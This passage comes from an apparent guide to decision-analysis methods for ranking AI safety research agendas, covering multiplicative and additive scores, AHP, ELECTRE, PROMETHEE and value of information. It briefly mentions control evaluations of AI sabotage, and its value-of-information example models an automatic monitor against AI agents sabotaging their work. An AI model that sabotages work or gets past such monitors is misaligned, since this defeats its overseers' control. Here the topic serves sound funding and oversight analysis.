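Good done per dollar is also a product, so a funder can make the same mistake. By the officer's earlier estimates, agenda A does about twice as much good per dollar as B, and B does 2.4 times as much as C. Suppose she measures neglectedness as 1 divided by spending, gives each estimate a value in proportion to its distance from the worst on the list, and adds the values using weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A then scores 60, C 40 and B 26, so she would fund C before B.

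Taking logarithms first restores the right order, with scores of 63 for A, 51 for B and 37 for C. She can then no longer choose the weights by preference, because each must be proportional to the logarithm of its factor's range. Importance varies fivefold across her list and the other two factors vary tenfold, which gives weights of 0.26, 0.37 and 0.37. The result is the 80,000 Hours rubric on a different scale.

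So a funder who cares only about good done per dollar does not need swing weights. They are useful to a foundation that has several goals that no formula combines, such as reducing risk from AI and increasing the supply of trained researchers.

### Must an agenda excel on every factor?

A common argument for multiplying is that a good agenda must excel on every factor, and that a sum lets strengths offset a fatal weakness. A sum can do this, since A wins under the first set of weights despite having the worst tractability on the list.

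But A also won when the officer multiplied her ratings. A product lets strengths compensate for weaknesses too. For example, an agenda rated 5, 5 and 1 scores 25, ahead of one rated 3, 3 and 2 at 18. Only a rating of zero, or close to it, rules an agenda out. If the officer thinks no agenda rated below 3 on tractability deserves money, she can remove them before scoring, as the guide suggests. That removes A and leaves B ahead of C by 56 to 40.

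A more careful version of the argument is that the factors reinforce each other, so that high tractability is worth more in an important agenda. Keeney and Raiffa's textbook on decisions with multiple objectives, the basis of the lectures by Panchal, in *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, has a formula for this:

1 + *Ku* = (1 + *Kk*₁*u*₁)(1 + *Kk*₂*u*₂)(1 + *Kk*₃*u*₃)

Here *u* is the utility of the whole agenda, and *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ are the utilities of its levels on the three factors, each running from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Utilities differ from the values used so far because they come from choices between gambles, so they also reflect attitudes to risk. Each *k* is the utility of an agenda that is best on the corresponding factor and worst on the other two. If *k*₁ is 0.2, the officer is indifferent between having such an agenda for certain and taking a gamble with a 20 per cent chance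 of an agenda that is best on all three factors and an 80 per cent chance of one that is worst on all three.

The three *k*s determine *K*, because an agenda that is best on everything must have a utility of 1. If the *k*s add up to 1, *K* is zero and the formula is a weighted sum. If they add up to less than 1, *K* is positive and the factors reinforce each other. If they add up to more than 1, *K* is negative and one strength partly substitutes for another.

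Suppose the *k*s are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, half the officer's first weights, which makes *K* exactly 5. If her utilities equal her earlier values divided by 100, the right-hand side is 2 × 1 × 1.5 = 3 for A, which gives a utility of 0.40. For B it is 1.6 × 1.5 × 1.3 = 3.12, which gives 0.424. C's utility is 0.20. B now ranks above A because none of B's factors is very weak.

She can check the sign of *K* by comparing two coin tosses, both with neglectedness at its worst. The first gives her an agenda that is either best on both importance and tractability or worst on both. The second gives her one that is best on one of the two and worst on the other. Each factor has an even chance of being at its best in both tosses, so she would be indifferent if *K* were zero. With *K* at 5, the first toss has an expected utility of 0.3 and the second 0.2.

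Multiplying raw ratings from 1 to 5 is a special case of the formula in which the utilities are evenly spaced, every *k* is about 0.032 and *K* is 124. This assumes that an agenda rated 5, 1 and 1 is worth the same as a gamble with a 3.2 per cent chance of an agenda rated 5 on everything and otherwise one rated 1 on everything. Numbering the boxes from 0 to 4 instead reduces that chance to zero. The officer has never said that she agrees with either figure.

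Keeney's *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974) gives conditions under which a person's utility must be either additive or multiplicative. There are only as many conditions as factors, and each concerns a trade-off between two factors or a gamble on one. Keeney applied the method to a six-factor decision about Mexico City's airports.

### Is neglectedness worth anything in itself?

Suppose two agendas would do the same good with the foundation's next million dollars, but one has ten researchers and the other has two hundred. If the officer would not pay extra to support the smaller one, she doesn't value neglectedness for its own sake. She uses it as evidence about marginal returns, so it belongs in her estimate of what the money would achieve.

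The guide similarly tells analysts to list what they need and leave out the means of getting it. In its example, training capacity can be a criterion, but the number of trainers can't, because hiring trainers is only one way to increase capacity. By that standard, tractability isn't something the officer wants for its own sake either.

Some funders have reasons to prefer a small field. They may want to fund a variety of agendas in case the popular ones all fail, or to have the founder's influence that Critch mentioned. They would do better to state that aim and score it directly, since headcount measures it poorly.

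In the running example, if the officer drops neglectedness and still values the other two swings equally, each gets a weight of 0.5. B then scores 55, while A and C each score 50. So A came first only because the score included neglectedness, which she may not value.

### The analytic hierarchy process

Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process (1977) also ends in a weighted sum but builds it from ratios. The officer compares two items at a time and says how many times as important or as good one is as the other. She can answer in words, which the method converts into numbers: 1 for equal, 3 for moderate dominance, 5 for strong, 7 for very strong and 9 for extreme.

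She enters the answers in a square table *M*. If importance counts for twice as much as neglectedness, the cell in the importance row and the neglectedness column holds 2, and the opposite cell holds 1/2. The weights are the numbers *w*, adding up to 1, that satisfy

*Mw* = *λw*

where *λ* is the largest number for which this is possible. Mathematicians call *w* the principal eigenvector. If importance and tractability are equal and each is twice neglectedness, the weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and *λ* is 3, the number of factors.

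If the officer instead says that importance is four times neglectedness and keeps her other answers, her answers contradict each other. The weights become about 0.47, 0.38 and 0.15, and *λ* rises to 3.05. Saaty's consistency ratio compares this rise with the average rise for tables filled in at random. Her ratio is about 0.05, and Saaty accepts ratios up to 0.10.

Passing this check is weak reassurance. *A critical analysis of the eigenvalue method used to derive priorities*, by Bana e Costa and Vansnick, gives an example in which a judge says that one option is 4 times as good as a second, and the second 5 times as good as a third. The weights the method derives from all the judge's answers make these ratios 3.83 and 3.39, which reverses their order. The answers pass the check with a consistency ratio of 0.05, even though other weights would have kept all of the judge's ratios in order.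 Another set of answers has an even better consistency ratio, 0.03, although no weights can keep its ratios in order.

#### Adding an agenda reverses the order of two others

Users of the method also compare the options in pairs under each factor, then turn the results into shares that add up to 1. Suppose A is three times as important as B, B is four times as tractable as A, and the two factors have equal weight. The officer then adds B2, an agenda with the same ratings as B.

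| Agendas compared | Agenda | Importance share | Tractability share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.475 |
| | B | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.525 |
| A, B and B2 | A | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.356 |
| | B | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.322 |
| | B2 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.322 |

A overtakes B, even though A is still three times as important as B and B is still four times as tractable as A. The new agenda takes a large share of tractability and a small share of importance, so B's advantage shrinks more than A's. This is the same error as stretching a value scale without correcting its weight. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (Wedley and Wijnmalen, 2004) shows that linking the weights to how the shares are calculated prevents the error.

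Saaty (1996), in *Ratio Scales Are Fundamental in Decision Making*, defends such reversals. He argues that somebody may like a hat less after seeing many copies of it and choose another. For cases where copies should not matter, such as a university that wants as many excellent students as possible, the method has an "ideal mode" that divides each score by the best score on that factor. In this mode, B stays first with or without B2.

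Duplicate agendas may well be worth less, since two teams could make the same discovery. But the officer has only put B2 on a list, and nobody has funded it or discovered anything by pursuing it. If she expects overlap, she can account for it in her estimate of importance.

Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, calls the method's rankings arbitrary because users set the weights on the factors independently of the options below them. He recommends combining the method with multiattribute utility theory. Salo and Hämäläinen (1996), in *On the Measurement of Preferences in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, similarly suggest having users compare differences in value, such as the swing on importance against the swing on tractability, which makes the process a variant of the additive method.

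#### Do the answers form a ratio scale?

Saaty argues that the weights are on a ratio scale because any multiple of *w* also solves the equation. But any multiple would also solve it if the officer had filled in the table at random, and Saaty says that scales from arbitrary judgements are as meaningless as the numbers that went into them. So the dispute is about whether people who say "three times as important" are reporting a ratio.

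Bernasconi, Choirat and Seri (2010), in *The Analytic Hierarchy Process and the Theory of Measurement*, tested this idea with newer theories of measurement, in which people can judge ratios but distort them when they put them into numbers. Earlier psychology experiments had given evidence that people do distort their answers, and that they don't simply raise every ratio to the same power. In their own experiment, Bernasconi and colleagues found that distortion caused more of the inconsistency than random error did, so asking the officer to be more careful or averaging repeated answers would not solve the problem.

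### The best case for crude scoring

Simple scores often predict well, even without carefully chosen weights. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared several ways of predicting an outcome from a few measurements. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome, where 1 is perfect. The random weights had the right sign but were otherwise arbitrary, and the regression weights were fitted to some cases and tested on others.

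| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois graduate students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
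| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Equal weights beat the average judge every time and beat regression in three cases out of four. Dawes attributes this to experts being good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the doctors had recorded did.

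Equal weights can also settle an argument. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and the public debate had mixed up questions of ballistics and policy. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and had ballistics experts rate the candidates on each aim. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers made them equal. They found a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker and less likely to cause serious injury than the one in use, and all sides accepted it.

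Dawes was defending sums, and he insisted on standardising the measurements first so that they varied by similar amounts. Some of his defence also applies to products, because the product and the plain sum have a correlation of 0.90 across all 125 combinations of ratings on the officer's form. The ellipse experiment supports this too. The experimenters calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying its features in pairs and adding the results, and a plain sum of the features still had a correlation of 0.97 with those values.

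Weights matter little, however, only if the factors aren't negatively correlated. Dawes notes that *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of 0.80 when *X* and *Y* are unrelated. The correlation between the two sums falls to 0.50 if *X* and *Y* have a correlation of −0.5, and to zero if they have a correlation of −0.8. Importance and tractability have a correlation of −0.98 across the officer's three agendas. The correlation should be less extreme in longer lists, but it is probably still negative.

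All of Dawes's evidence also comes from cases with an outcome to predict. He recommended simple scores even where nobody can measure the outcome, as long as people know which measurements point in the right direction, and he challenged critics to explain why the results would differ there. The direction is clear for importance and tractability, but it is less clear that a high neglectedness rating predicts more good per dollar, since a field may be empty because earlier researchers found nothing in it.

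A funder could test the weights by recording scores now and comparing them with results later. Fitting weights by regression would take 15 to 20 finished projects per factor, or 45 to 60 for three factors, though fewer would give a first idea of whether equal weights predict anything. If the result is a judgement, such as a panel's view of which projects succeeded, the panel should give it before seeing the scores. Dawes describes studies of couples who counted how often they made love and how often they argued. The difference between the two counts correlated with happiness at 0.40 in one study and 0.81 in another, and he suspected that the second figure was higher because those couples rated their happiness after counting. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, repeats the warning and adds that one woman decided to file for divorce after looking at her totals.

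## Comparing agendas in pairs with outranking methods

To build a weighted sum, the officer has to say how much extra importance makes up for a loss of tractability, and she may not be able to. According to Bouyssou, in *Outranking Methods*, analysts in France had trouble using value functions in practice in the late 1960s and developed methods that require less from the decision maker. The best known are Bernard Roy's ELECTRE methods.

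Roy proposed comparing options two at a time. One agenda outranks another if there are enough reasons to say that it is at least as good and no essential reason to deny it. The first condition, concordance, is met if the first agenda is at least as good on a weighted majority of factors. The second is a veto, which blocks the claim if the first agenda is very much worse on any of the remaining factors. If neither agenda outranks the other, they are incomparable, and the method leaves them unordered.

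### ELECTRE I on the three agendas

ELECTRE I is the oldest and simplest of these methods. For each ordered pair, the officer calculates a concordance index:

*c*(A, B) = total weight of the factors on which A is at least as good as B / total weight of all factors

A outranks B if the index reaches a threshold she chose and no veto applies. Suppose she gives the three factors equal weights, sets the threshold at 0.6 and applies a veto when an agenda trails by 3 points or more on any factor.

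| Claim | Factors in favour | Concordance | Largest shortfall | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at least as good as B | importance, neglectedness | 0.67 | 1 | A outranks B |
| B at least as good as A | tractability | 0.33 | 1 | no majority |
| B at least as good as C | importance, neglectedness | 0.67 | 2 | B outranks C |
| C at least as good as B | tractability | 0.33 | 1 | no majority |
| A at least as good as C | importance, neglectedness | 0.67 | 3 | veto |
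| C at least as good as A | tractability | 0.33 | 2 | no majority |

So A outranks B and B outranks C, but A and C are incomparable, because A's tractability is 2 and C's is 5.

ELECTRE I then produces a shortlist, called the kernel. No agenda on the shortlist may outrank another, and each agenda left off must be outranked by at least one on it. Here the shortlist is A and C. B drops out because A outranks it. C stays, even though B outranks it, because B is not on the shortlist.

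The officer now has to choose between an important agenda that is hard to advance and a less important one that is easy to advance. The method has removed the compromise agenda, which some funders would have liked best.

### Choosing the weights and the veto

The officer can't reuse her swing weights here, because a weight in ELECTRE is a number of votes, not a rate of exchange. Bouyssou points out that the exact weights don't matter as long as the same groups of factors win. With equal weights, any threshold above one-third and up to two-thirds gives the officer the same results.

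Larger changes do alter the shortlist. If tractability has more than 40 but less than 60 per cent of the votes, neither side reaches the threshold, and all three agendas are shortlisted. With 60 per cent or more, tractability decides every comparison by itself, and only C is shortlisted.

Bouyssou suggests setting a veto by comparing imaginary options. The officer might picture one agenda rated 5, 1 and 5 for importance, tractability and neglectedness, and another rated 4, 5 and 4. If she would accept the first as at least as good as the second, she doesn't need a veto on tractability. If not, she raises the first agenda's tractability one box at a time until she accepts it. If she accepts it at 3 but not at 2, the result is the veto used above.

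Her answer affects the result:

| Veto when an agenda trails by | Outranking relations | Shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point or more | none | A, B, C |
| 2 points or more | A over B | A, C |
| 3 points or more | A over B, B over C | A, C |
| 4 points or more | A over B, A over C, B over C | A |

The first row is simply dominance. Each relaxation of the veto settles more pairs, at a greater risk of settling them wrongly.

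Figueira, Greco and colleagues (2010) say in *Electre Methods* that the analyst and the decision-maker construct weights and veto thresholds together as working hypotheses, and that the decision-maker has no true values for them already in mind. The officer should therefore report the whole table, not only the row she likes.

### What recoding leaves alone

The majority count uses only the order of the ratings, so any recoding that keeps that order leaves the result unchanged. The officer could number the boxes 0 to 4 or 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, and A would still beat B on two of the three factors.

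A veto of "3 points" does depend on the numbers. If she codes the tractability boxes as 1, 3, 4, 4.5 and 5, A trails C by only 2 points, so the veto no longer applies and A is alone on the shortlist. She can prevent this by stating the veto in terms of boxes, for example that no agenda in the bottom two tractability boxes may outrank one in the top box. Bouyssou notes that the method needs only a list of the differences that count as large, which requires no numbers.

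Later versions of ELECTRE also allow for imprecise ratings. An indifference threshold marks the largest difference that the officer would ignore, and a preference threshold the point at which a difference counts in full. Figueira and colleagues compare two options on four equally weighted criteria, scored from 0 to 10:

| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
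| First | 9.5 | 9.5 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 8.125 |
| Second | 8.3 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 8.5 | 8.100 |

The first option has the higher average, but raising the second's score of 7.3 to 7.5 reverses the order. With an indifference threshold of 1 and a preference threshold of 2, that change has no effect. The concordance index is 0.75 for the first option over the second and 0.9 for the second over the first. Figueira and colleagues print 0.8 for the second index, but the four terms they add come to 0.9. A veto at 3 points would also stop the first option from outranking the second, because the first trails by 3.1 on the last criterion.

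With these refinements, ELECTRE's verdicts may no longer be meaningful on purely ordinal scales. Figueira and colleagues report Martel and Roy's finding that the verdicts are meaningful on such scales if the two thresholds coincide. If the thresholds differ, the method interpolates between them, and verdicts that depend on this zone are meaningful only if differences between scores can be compared.

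### Three factors make a poor electorate

Figueira and colleagues recommend ELECTRE for problems with more than five criteria, up to twelve or thirteen. The officer has three, or two if she drops neglectedness. With two equally weighted criteria, a majority would have to include both, so none of her agendas would outrank another.

Ties can also lead to cycles. Woodside and Hendrycks rated twelve areas with one to three dots on importance, tractability and neglectedness. Under ELECTRE I with equal weights, a threshold of 0.6 and a veto at two dots, interpretable uncertainty outranks adversarial robustness, because the two tie on tractability and neglectedness and interpretable uncertainty trails by only one dot on importance. By the same reasoning, adversarial robustness outranks trojans, and trojans outrank honest AI. But honest AI outranks interpretable uncertainty, which it matches or beats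 on every factor.

Links like these join all twelve areas in a single circle. ELECTRE I treats the members of a circle as one item, so all twelve end up on the shortlist. Raising the threshold above two-thirds would break the circle, but with three equal votes that again requires unanimity. For this table, the officer learns more from checking dominance directly.

### PROMETHEE

PROMETHEE, another family of outranking methods, gives no credit for ties. Brans, Vincke and Mareschal (1986), in *How to select and how to rank projects*, have the user choose a preference function for each factor. This function converts one option's lead over another into a number from 0 (no preference) to 1 (strict preference). They recommend six functions, where *d* is the lead and the user sets the constants *q*, *p* and *σ*.

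| Function | Strength of preference | What the ratings must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 1 for any lead | order |
| Quasi-criterion | 0 up to *q*, then 1 | order, and which leads are large |
| Level | 0 up to *q*, ½ up to *p*, then 1 | order, and which leads are medium or large |
| Linear | *d*/*p* up to *p*, then 1 | comparable differences |
| Linear with indifference | 0 up to *q*, rising steadily to 1 at *p* | comparable differences |
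| Gaussian | 1 − exp(−*d*²/2*σ*²) | comparable differences |

As published, every function except the first uses numerical differences. But the officer could restate the quasi-criterion and level functions as lists of pairs of boxes, as she could with the veto.

Next, she takes the weighted average of the preferences over all factors to measure how strongly she prefers A to B overall. The average of this measure over all of A's rivals is A's leaving flow, and the average strength of her preference for each rival over A is A's entering flow. PROMETHEE I ranks one agenda above another only if the two flows don't conflict, so some pairs can stay incomparable. PROMETHEE II subtracts the entering flow from the leaving flow and ranks all the agendas by this net flow.

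With equal weights and the usual preference function, the net flows are 0.33 for A, 0 for B and −0.33 for C. No recoding of the scores can change these flows. The method also has no veto, so A's weak tractability loses it only one vote.

*Note on the PROMETHEE net flow computation* (Mareschal, 2015) shows that PROMETHEE II with the usual function is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting method that ranks candidates by their average position. With the linear function, it is equivalent to a weighted sum if all factors share a *p* at least as large as the range of ratings. The officer's ratings of 1 to 5 then put A first, with B and C tied. If she codes the top tractability box as 10 and raises *p* to 9, C comes first. Choosing the linear function can therefore make the ranking depend on her coding again, which she was trying to avoid.

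Thresholds may matter less than they seem to. Brans and colleagues randomly changed the thresholds in 21 problems within a range of 20 per cent. The new PROMETHEE rankings had an average correlation of 0.98 with the originals, compared with 0.94 to 0.95 for ELECTRE III. However, rankings were less stable when the criteria disagreed and when many differences lay close to a threshold. The criteria probably disagree in lists of research agendas, because the factors are negatively correlated.

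### Cycles and unwanted influences

Majority votes can go round in circles even without ties. Here are three more invented agendas:

| Agenda | Importance | Tractability | Neglectedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| G | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| H | 3 | 4 | 5 |

F beats G on importance and neglectedness, G beats H on importance and tractability, and H beats F on tractability and neglectedness. None trails another by 3 points, so no veto breaks the cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox, with factors in place of voters. If three factors each ranked three agendas at random, 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 6 per cent, would produce a cycle. A cycle is more likely with longer lists. Figueira and colleagues cite a calculation by Gehrlein that puts the probability at 50 per cent for 25 voters and 11 candidates.

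Arrow's theorem shows why a better voting rule can't remove the difficulty. Suppose a rule must turn any set of rankings of three or more options into one complete, consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and order any two options only by how the voters rank those two. Arrow proved that the only rules that meet all these conditions make one voter a dictator, which here would mean ranking agendas by a single factor. ELECTRE I compares each pair without reference to other options, but doesn't guarantee a complete, consistent ranking. PROMETHEE II gives a complete ranking, but other options can affect the order of a pair. The theorem doesn't apply to multiplied scores because they depend on the sizes of the ratings as well as their order, which requires rating scales with true zeros.

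The officer's example shows how other options influence the result. If her list contains only B and C, ELECTRE I shortlists B alone. When she adds A, the shortlist becomes A and C, although nothing about B or C has changed.

PROMETHEE II is open to manipulation. Suppose someone who favours C adds three agendas that nobody would fund, each rated 1, 4 and 1. C beats them on all three factors, while A and B lose to them on tractability. With the usual function, C's net flow rises to 0.47, ahead of 0.33 for A and 0.20 for B, so C moves from last place to first.

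Wang and Triantaphyllou (2004), in *Some ranking irregularities when the electre method is used for decision-making*, found similar problems in ELECTRE II and III, which produce rankings. When they replaced an option that was not the best with a worse one and changed nothing else, a different option sometimes came out best. Wang and Triantaphyllou (2008), in *Ranking irregularities when evaluating alternatives by using some ELECTRE methods*, reported "rather significant" rates of three types of irregularity in both simulated problems and real cases.

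Figueira and colleagues reply that a reversal shows that the comparison is fragile, and that a weighted sum can give stable results from numbers that mean very little. Both points are fair, but the officer will discover the fragility only if she removes agendas one at a time and reruns the method.

### How much better?

The officer can't learn from outranking how much better A is than B, because a one-box lead and a four-box lead earn the same vote. Figueira and colleagues accept that ELECTRE is unsuitable for anyone who needs a score for each option, and that other methods are usually better when all the criteria are quantitative.

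The loss can be large for a funder who wants the most good per dollar. Suppose importance, tractability and neglectedness are ratios whose product is good done per dollar. One agenda is 10 per cent ahead of another on both importance and neglectedness, but the second is five times as tractable. The second does about four times as much good per dollar, yet the first wins the vote by two to one. Even if a veto stops the first from outranking the second, the second still doesn't outrank the first.

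Outranking is better justified when a funder's aims have no common measure. Munda (2002), in *Social Multi-Criteria Evaluation*, argues that people may have an irreducible conflict over which common measure to use. He worked on a study of how the water system in Palermo, Sicily, should cope with a four-year drought. The options affected the water company's finances, the city's hygiene and the flow that river life needs. A team could calculate all these effects and still have no agreed monetary value for the river.

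A foundation that wants both safer AI and a fairer distribution of its benefits may be in that position, but one that only wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe is not. If the second foundation finds A and C incomparable, it doesn't yet know which reduces the risk more, and it could try to find out.

### Sorting agendas into classes

Many funders only need to sort agendas into a few classes, such as "fund readily" and "fund in exceptional cases", rather than rank them. ELECTRE TRI sorts options by comparing them with reference profiles instead of with each other. A profile can describe either the boundary of a class or a typical member, and a newer version of the method allows several profiles for each boundary (Bouyssou, Marchant and Pirlot, 2020, *A theoretical look at Electre Tri-nB and related sorting models*).

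Sorting agendas into three classes requires two boundary profiles. Suppose the officer sets the upper boundary at box 4 on every factor and the lower one at box 3. Under the stricter of ELECTRE TRI's two rules, an agenda enters the highest class whose lower boundary it outranks. With the same weights, threshold and veto as before, A and B each reach the upper profile on two of the three factors, which is enough to outrank it, so both enter the top class. C reaches box 4 only on tractability, so it goes in the middle class. If she tightens the veto to two boxes, A's tractability of 2 keeps it out of the top class, leaving only B.

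Full versions of the method soften the veto by combining support and opposition into a credibility index, as *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) describes. In Figueira and colleagues' formula for ELECTRE III, opposition on a factor, *d*, runs from 0 to 1. Credibility equals the concordance index *c*, multiplied by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *c*) for each factor where *d* exceeds *c*. If *c* is 0.67 and *d* is 0.8 on one factor, credibility falls to 0.4. If *d* is 1, it falls to zero.

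Sorting avoids the worst faults of the other methods because it compares each agenda only with the profiles. Adding another agenda can't change an agenda's class, and cycles among agendas can't arise. But the officer has to defend the profiles, and the top class may not fit her budget.

Two recent lists resemble the results of these methods, though neither is known to have been made with one. The first is *TAIS RFP*, Open Philanthropy's guide to its 2025 call for technical AI safety proposals (the funder is now named Coefficient Giving). It divides 21 research areas into three classes. Seven areas have a star, which marks the funder's favourites. One of these is control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would stop an AI trying to sabotage its developer. Another eleven, such as robust unlearning, have no mark. The other three have a dagger, which means that proposals must meet a high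 standard: more transparent architectures, conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI, and new moonshots for aligning superintelligence. Open Philanthropy advises applicants considering several areas to avoid those with a dagger and ideally choose one with a star.

As in ELECTRE TRI, the areas within a class have no order. Some of the rules for proposals also work like vetoes. For example, a proposal for a control evaluation is ineligible without a strong red team to play the part of the malicious AI, however good the rest is. But the guide gives no ratings or boundary profiles for the areas, so an applicant can't tell whether moonshots have a dagger because the funder considers them unlikely to work or because it expects few good proposals.

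The second list, *AI Security Priorities*, comes from the security company Irregular, the research organisation RAND and others. It has separate top tens for importance and cost-effectiveness. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems ranks first for importance (46.89) but scores only 0.18 for cost-effectiveness. A hub for security resources ranks first for cost-effectiveness (2.29) but scores only 8.75 for importance. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out.

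Keeping two lists leaves such projects incomparable, as an outranking method might. The lists are not independent, however, because the cost-effectiveness score is

average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

so anyone who treated the two lists as separate votes would count importance twice. The "+ 1" stands for the proposed project, and the formula assumes that it and every existing effort contribute equally.

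Importance has also been through a recoding. Experts rated it from 1 to 5, and the organisers replaced these numbers with −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to match the wording of the scoring guide. That gives the numbers a better basis than most, and the −10 even allows for harm. But a single 5 now counts as much as ten 4s. The organisers did not publish individual answers, but for these three projects only one pattern of answers fits the published averages and standard deviations:

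| Project | 5s | 4s | 3s | 2s | Average on 1 to 5 | Recoded average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National deterrence strategy | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4.00 | 46.89 |
| Confidential computing (hardware that protects AI models while they run) | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 4.36 | 42.73 |
| Auditing protocols for AI companies and systems | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3.83 | 36.83 |

On the original numbers, confidential computing beats the deterrence strategy. The recoding reverses their order because four 5s from nine raters is a larger share than four from eleven.

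Auditing protocols are the only project in both top tens by the published scores. Of the other 19 projects with published scores, they beat 11 on both measures, and none beats them on both. That would make them an easy choice for a funder who couldn't decide between the two lists, but their strong position on importance also depends on the recoding. On the original scale, they have the lowest average of the ten projects on the importance list.

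## Modelling what the research would change

Some research is valuable because somebody will act on the results. A funder can estimate the value of such research without rating it, by asking who will use the results and what they might do differently. The value of the results to a choice is the average improvement they make to its outcome. That value is zero if the users would make the same choice whatever the researchers found, however important the subject.

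Decision analysts call this the value of information. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, Schlaifer defined it in 1959 as an expected gain in money, and Raiffa and Schlaifer gave a version in 1961 for people who care about risk. The engineer Ronald Howard developed the theory from 1966.

### A test that changes the decision

In an invented example, an AI company has an automatic monitor meant to stop AI agents from sabotaging their work. The monitor fails with probability 0.3. Relying on it leads to a loss of 100, in some unit of harm, if it fails and no loss if it works. The company can instead have people check the agents' work, which leads to a loss of 20 whether or not the monitor would have worked.

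Without further research, relying on the monitor has an expected cost of 0.3 × 100 = 30, so the company pays 20 for human checks instead. If researchers could tell the company for certain whether the monitor works, it would pay for human checks only in the 30 per cent of cases where the monitor fails, and its expected cost would fall to 0.3 × 20 = 6. Perfect information is therefore worth 20 − 6 = 14.

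In general, write *C*(*a*, *θ*) for the cost of action *a* when the facts are *θ*, and E for an average weighted by probability. The expected value of perfect information is

EVPI = minₐ E[*C*(*a*, *θ*)] − E[minₐ *C*(*a*, *θ*)]

In the first term the company picks the cheapest action before it knows the facts, and in the second it picks afterwards.

Real studies sometimes give wrong results. Suppose a test flags 80 per cent of failing monitors, but also 10 per cent of working ones.

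| Test result | Probability | Chance that the monitor fails | Expected cost of relying on it | Best choice | Cost of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.31 | 0.77 | 77 | human checks | 20 |
| No alarm | 0.69 | 0.087 | 8.7 | rely on the monitor | 8.7 |

The average cost with the test is 0.31 × 20 + 0.69 × 8.7, or about 12.2, so the test is worth about 7.8. This is the expected value of sample information:

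EVSI = minₐ E[*C*(*a*, *θ*)] − E[minₐ E[*C*(*a*, *θ*) | *x*]]

where *x* is the result of the study. A funder should pay for the test if it costs less than 7.8 in the same unit.

*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) bases a funding rule on this comparison, for organisations trying out AI tools. A pilot gets money only if its EVSI exceeds its cost or somebody states another reason for it. The paper treats EVPI only as an upper bound, because a pilot's value depends on what that specific experiment can show. For example, a shadow run of a tool reveals the tool's errors but not its value, so the run has zero EVSI for a decision about value.

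### Ten times the harm, and the test is worth nothing

Now suppose that relying on a failing monitor costs 1,000 instead of 100. After a test with no alarm, the expected cost of relying on the monitor is 87, still far more than 20. The company will pay for human checks whatever the test shows, so the test is worth nothing.

If a rater measured importance by the harm from a failure, a multiplicative score would rise tenfold even though the test has lost all its value. The rater would multiply importance by ten and leave tractability unchanged, because the test is as easy to develop as before.

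| Cost of relying on a failing monitor | Best choice without research | Value of perfect information | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | rely | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | rely | 9 | 5.8 |
| 67 | nearly a tie | 14 | 9.8 |
| 100 | human checks | 14 | 7.8 |
| 200 | human checks | 14 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | human checks | 14 | 0 |

The test is worth most when the company can hardly decide between its options, and nothing when one option is clearly better.

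Perfect information is still worth 14 in the last row, so the subject deserves research even though this test does not. With the same rate of false alarms, a test would have to catch about 96 per cent of failures before the company would act on it. Several weak tests together could also be enough. If the company had three such tests with independent errors, and relied on the monitor only when none of them raised an alarm, the three together would be worth about 7.9. One or two of them would be worth nothing, so a funder who scored the tests one at a time would reject all three.

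These figures assume that the company uses the results well. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the value of information by what an ideally rational agent would gain, which is an upper bound for everyone else. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that people may misinterpret a signal or give it too much weight. In the last row, if the company treated a test that raised no alarm as proof of safety, its expected cost would rise from 20 to about 66, so it would have been better off without the test.

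### How health economists use it

Health economists use the same formulas to judge whether a clinical trial is worth running. ISPOR, a professional society in the field, set up a task force on the method. *Value of information analysis for research decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and Knies, 2020) explains that patients lose health whenever a health service with a fixed budget funds the wrong treatment, so evidence that makes such mistakes rarer has a value that analysts can calculate.

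The task force covers two more measures. The expected value of partial perfect information is the value of learning one input exactly, such as a drug's effect on survival. The expected net benefit of sampling is the EVSI minus the cost of the study. Analysts usually calculate the value for one patient and multiply it by the number of patients the decision will affect.

Unlike a funder of alignment research, these analysts know who will decide and what the options are, and they can measure the result in years of healthy life. Even so, *A Step Closer to Better Research Prioritization?*, an editorial on the task force's reports, notes that research funders do not routinely use such quantitative methods.

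### Questions that would change forecasters' minds

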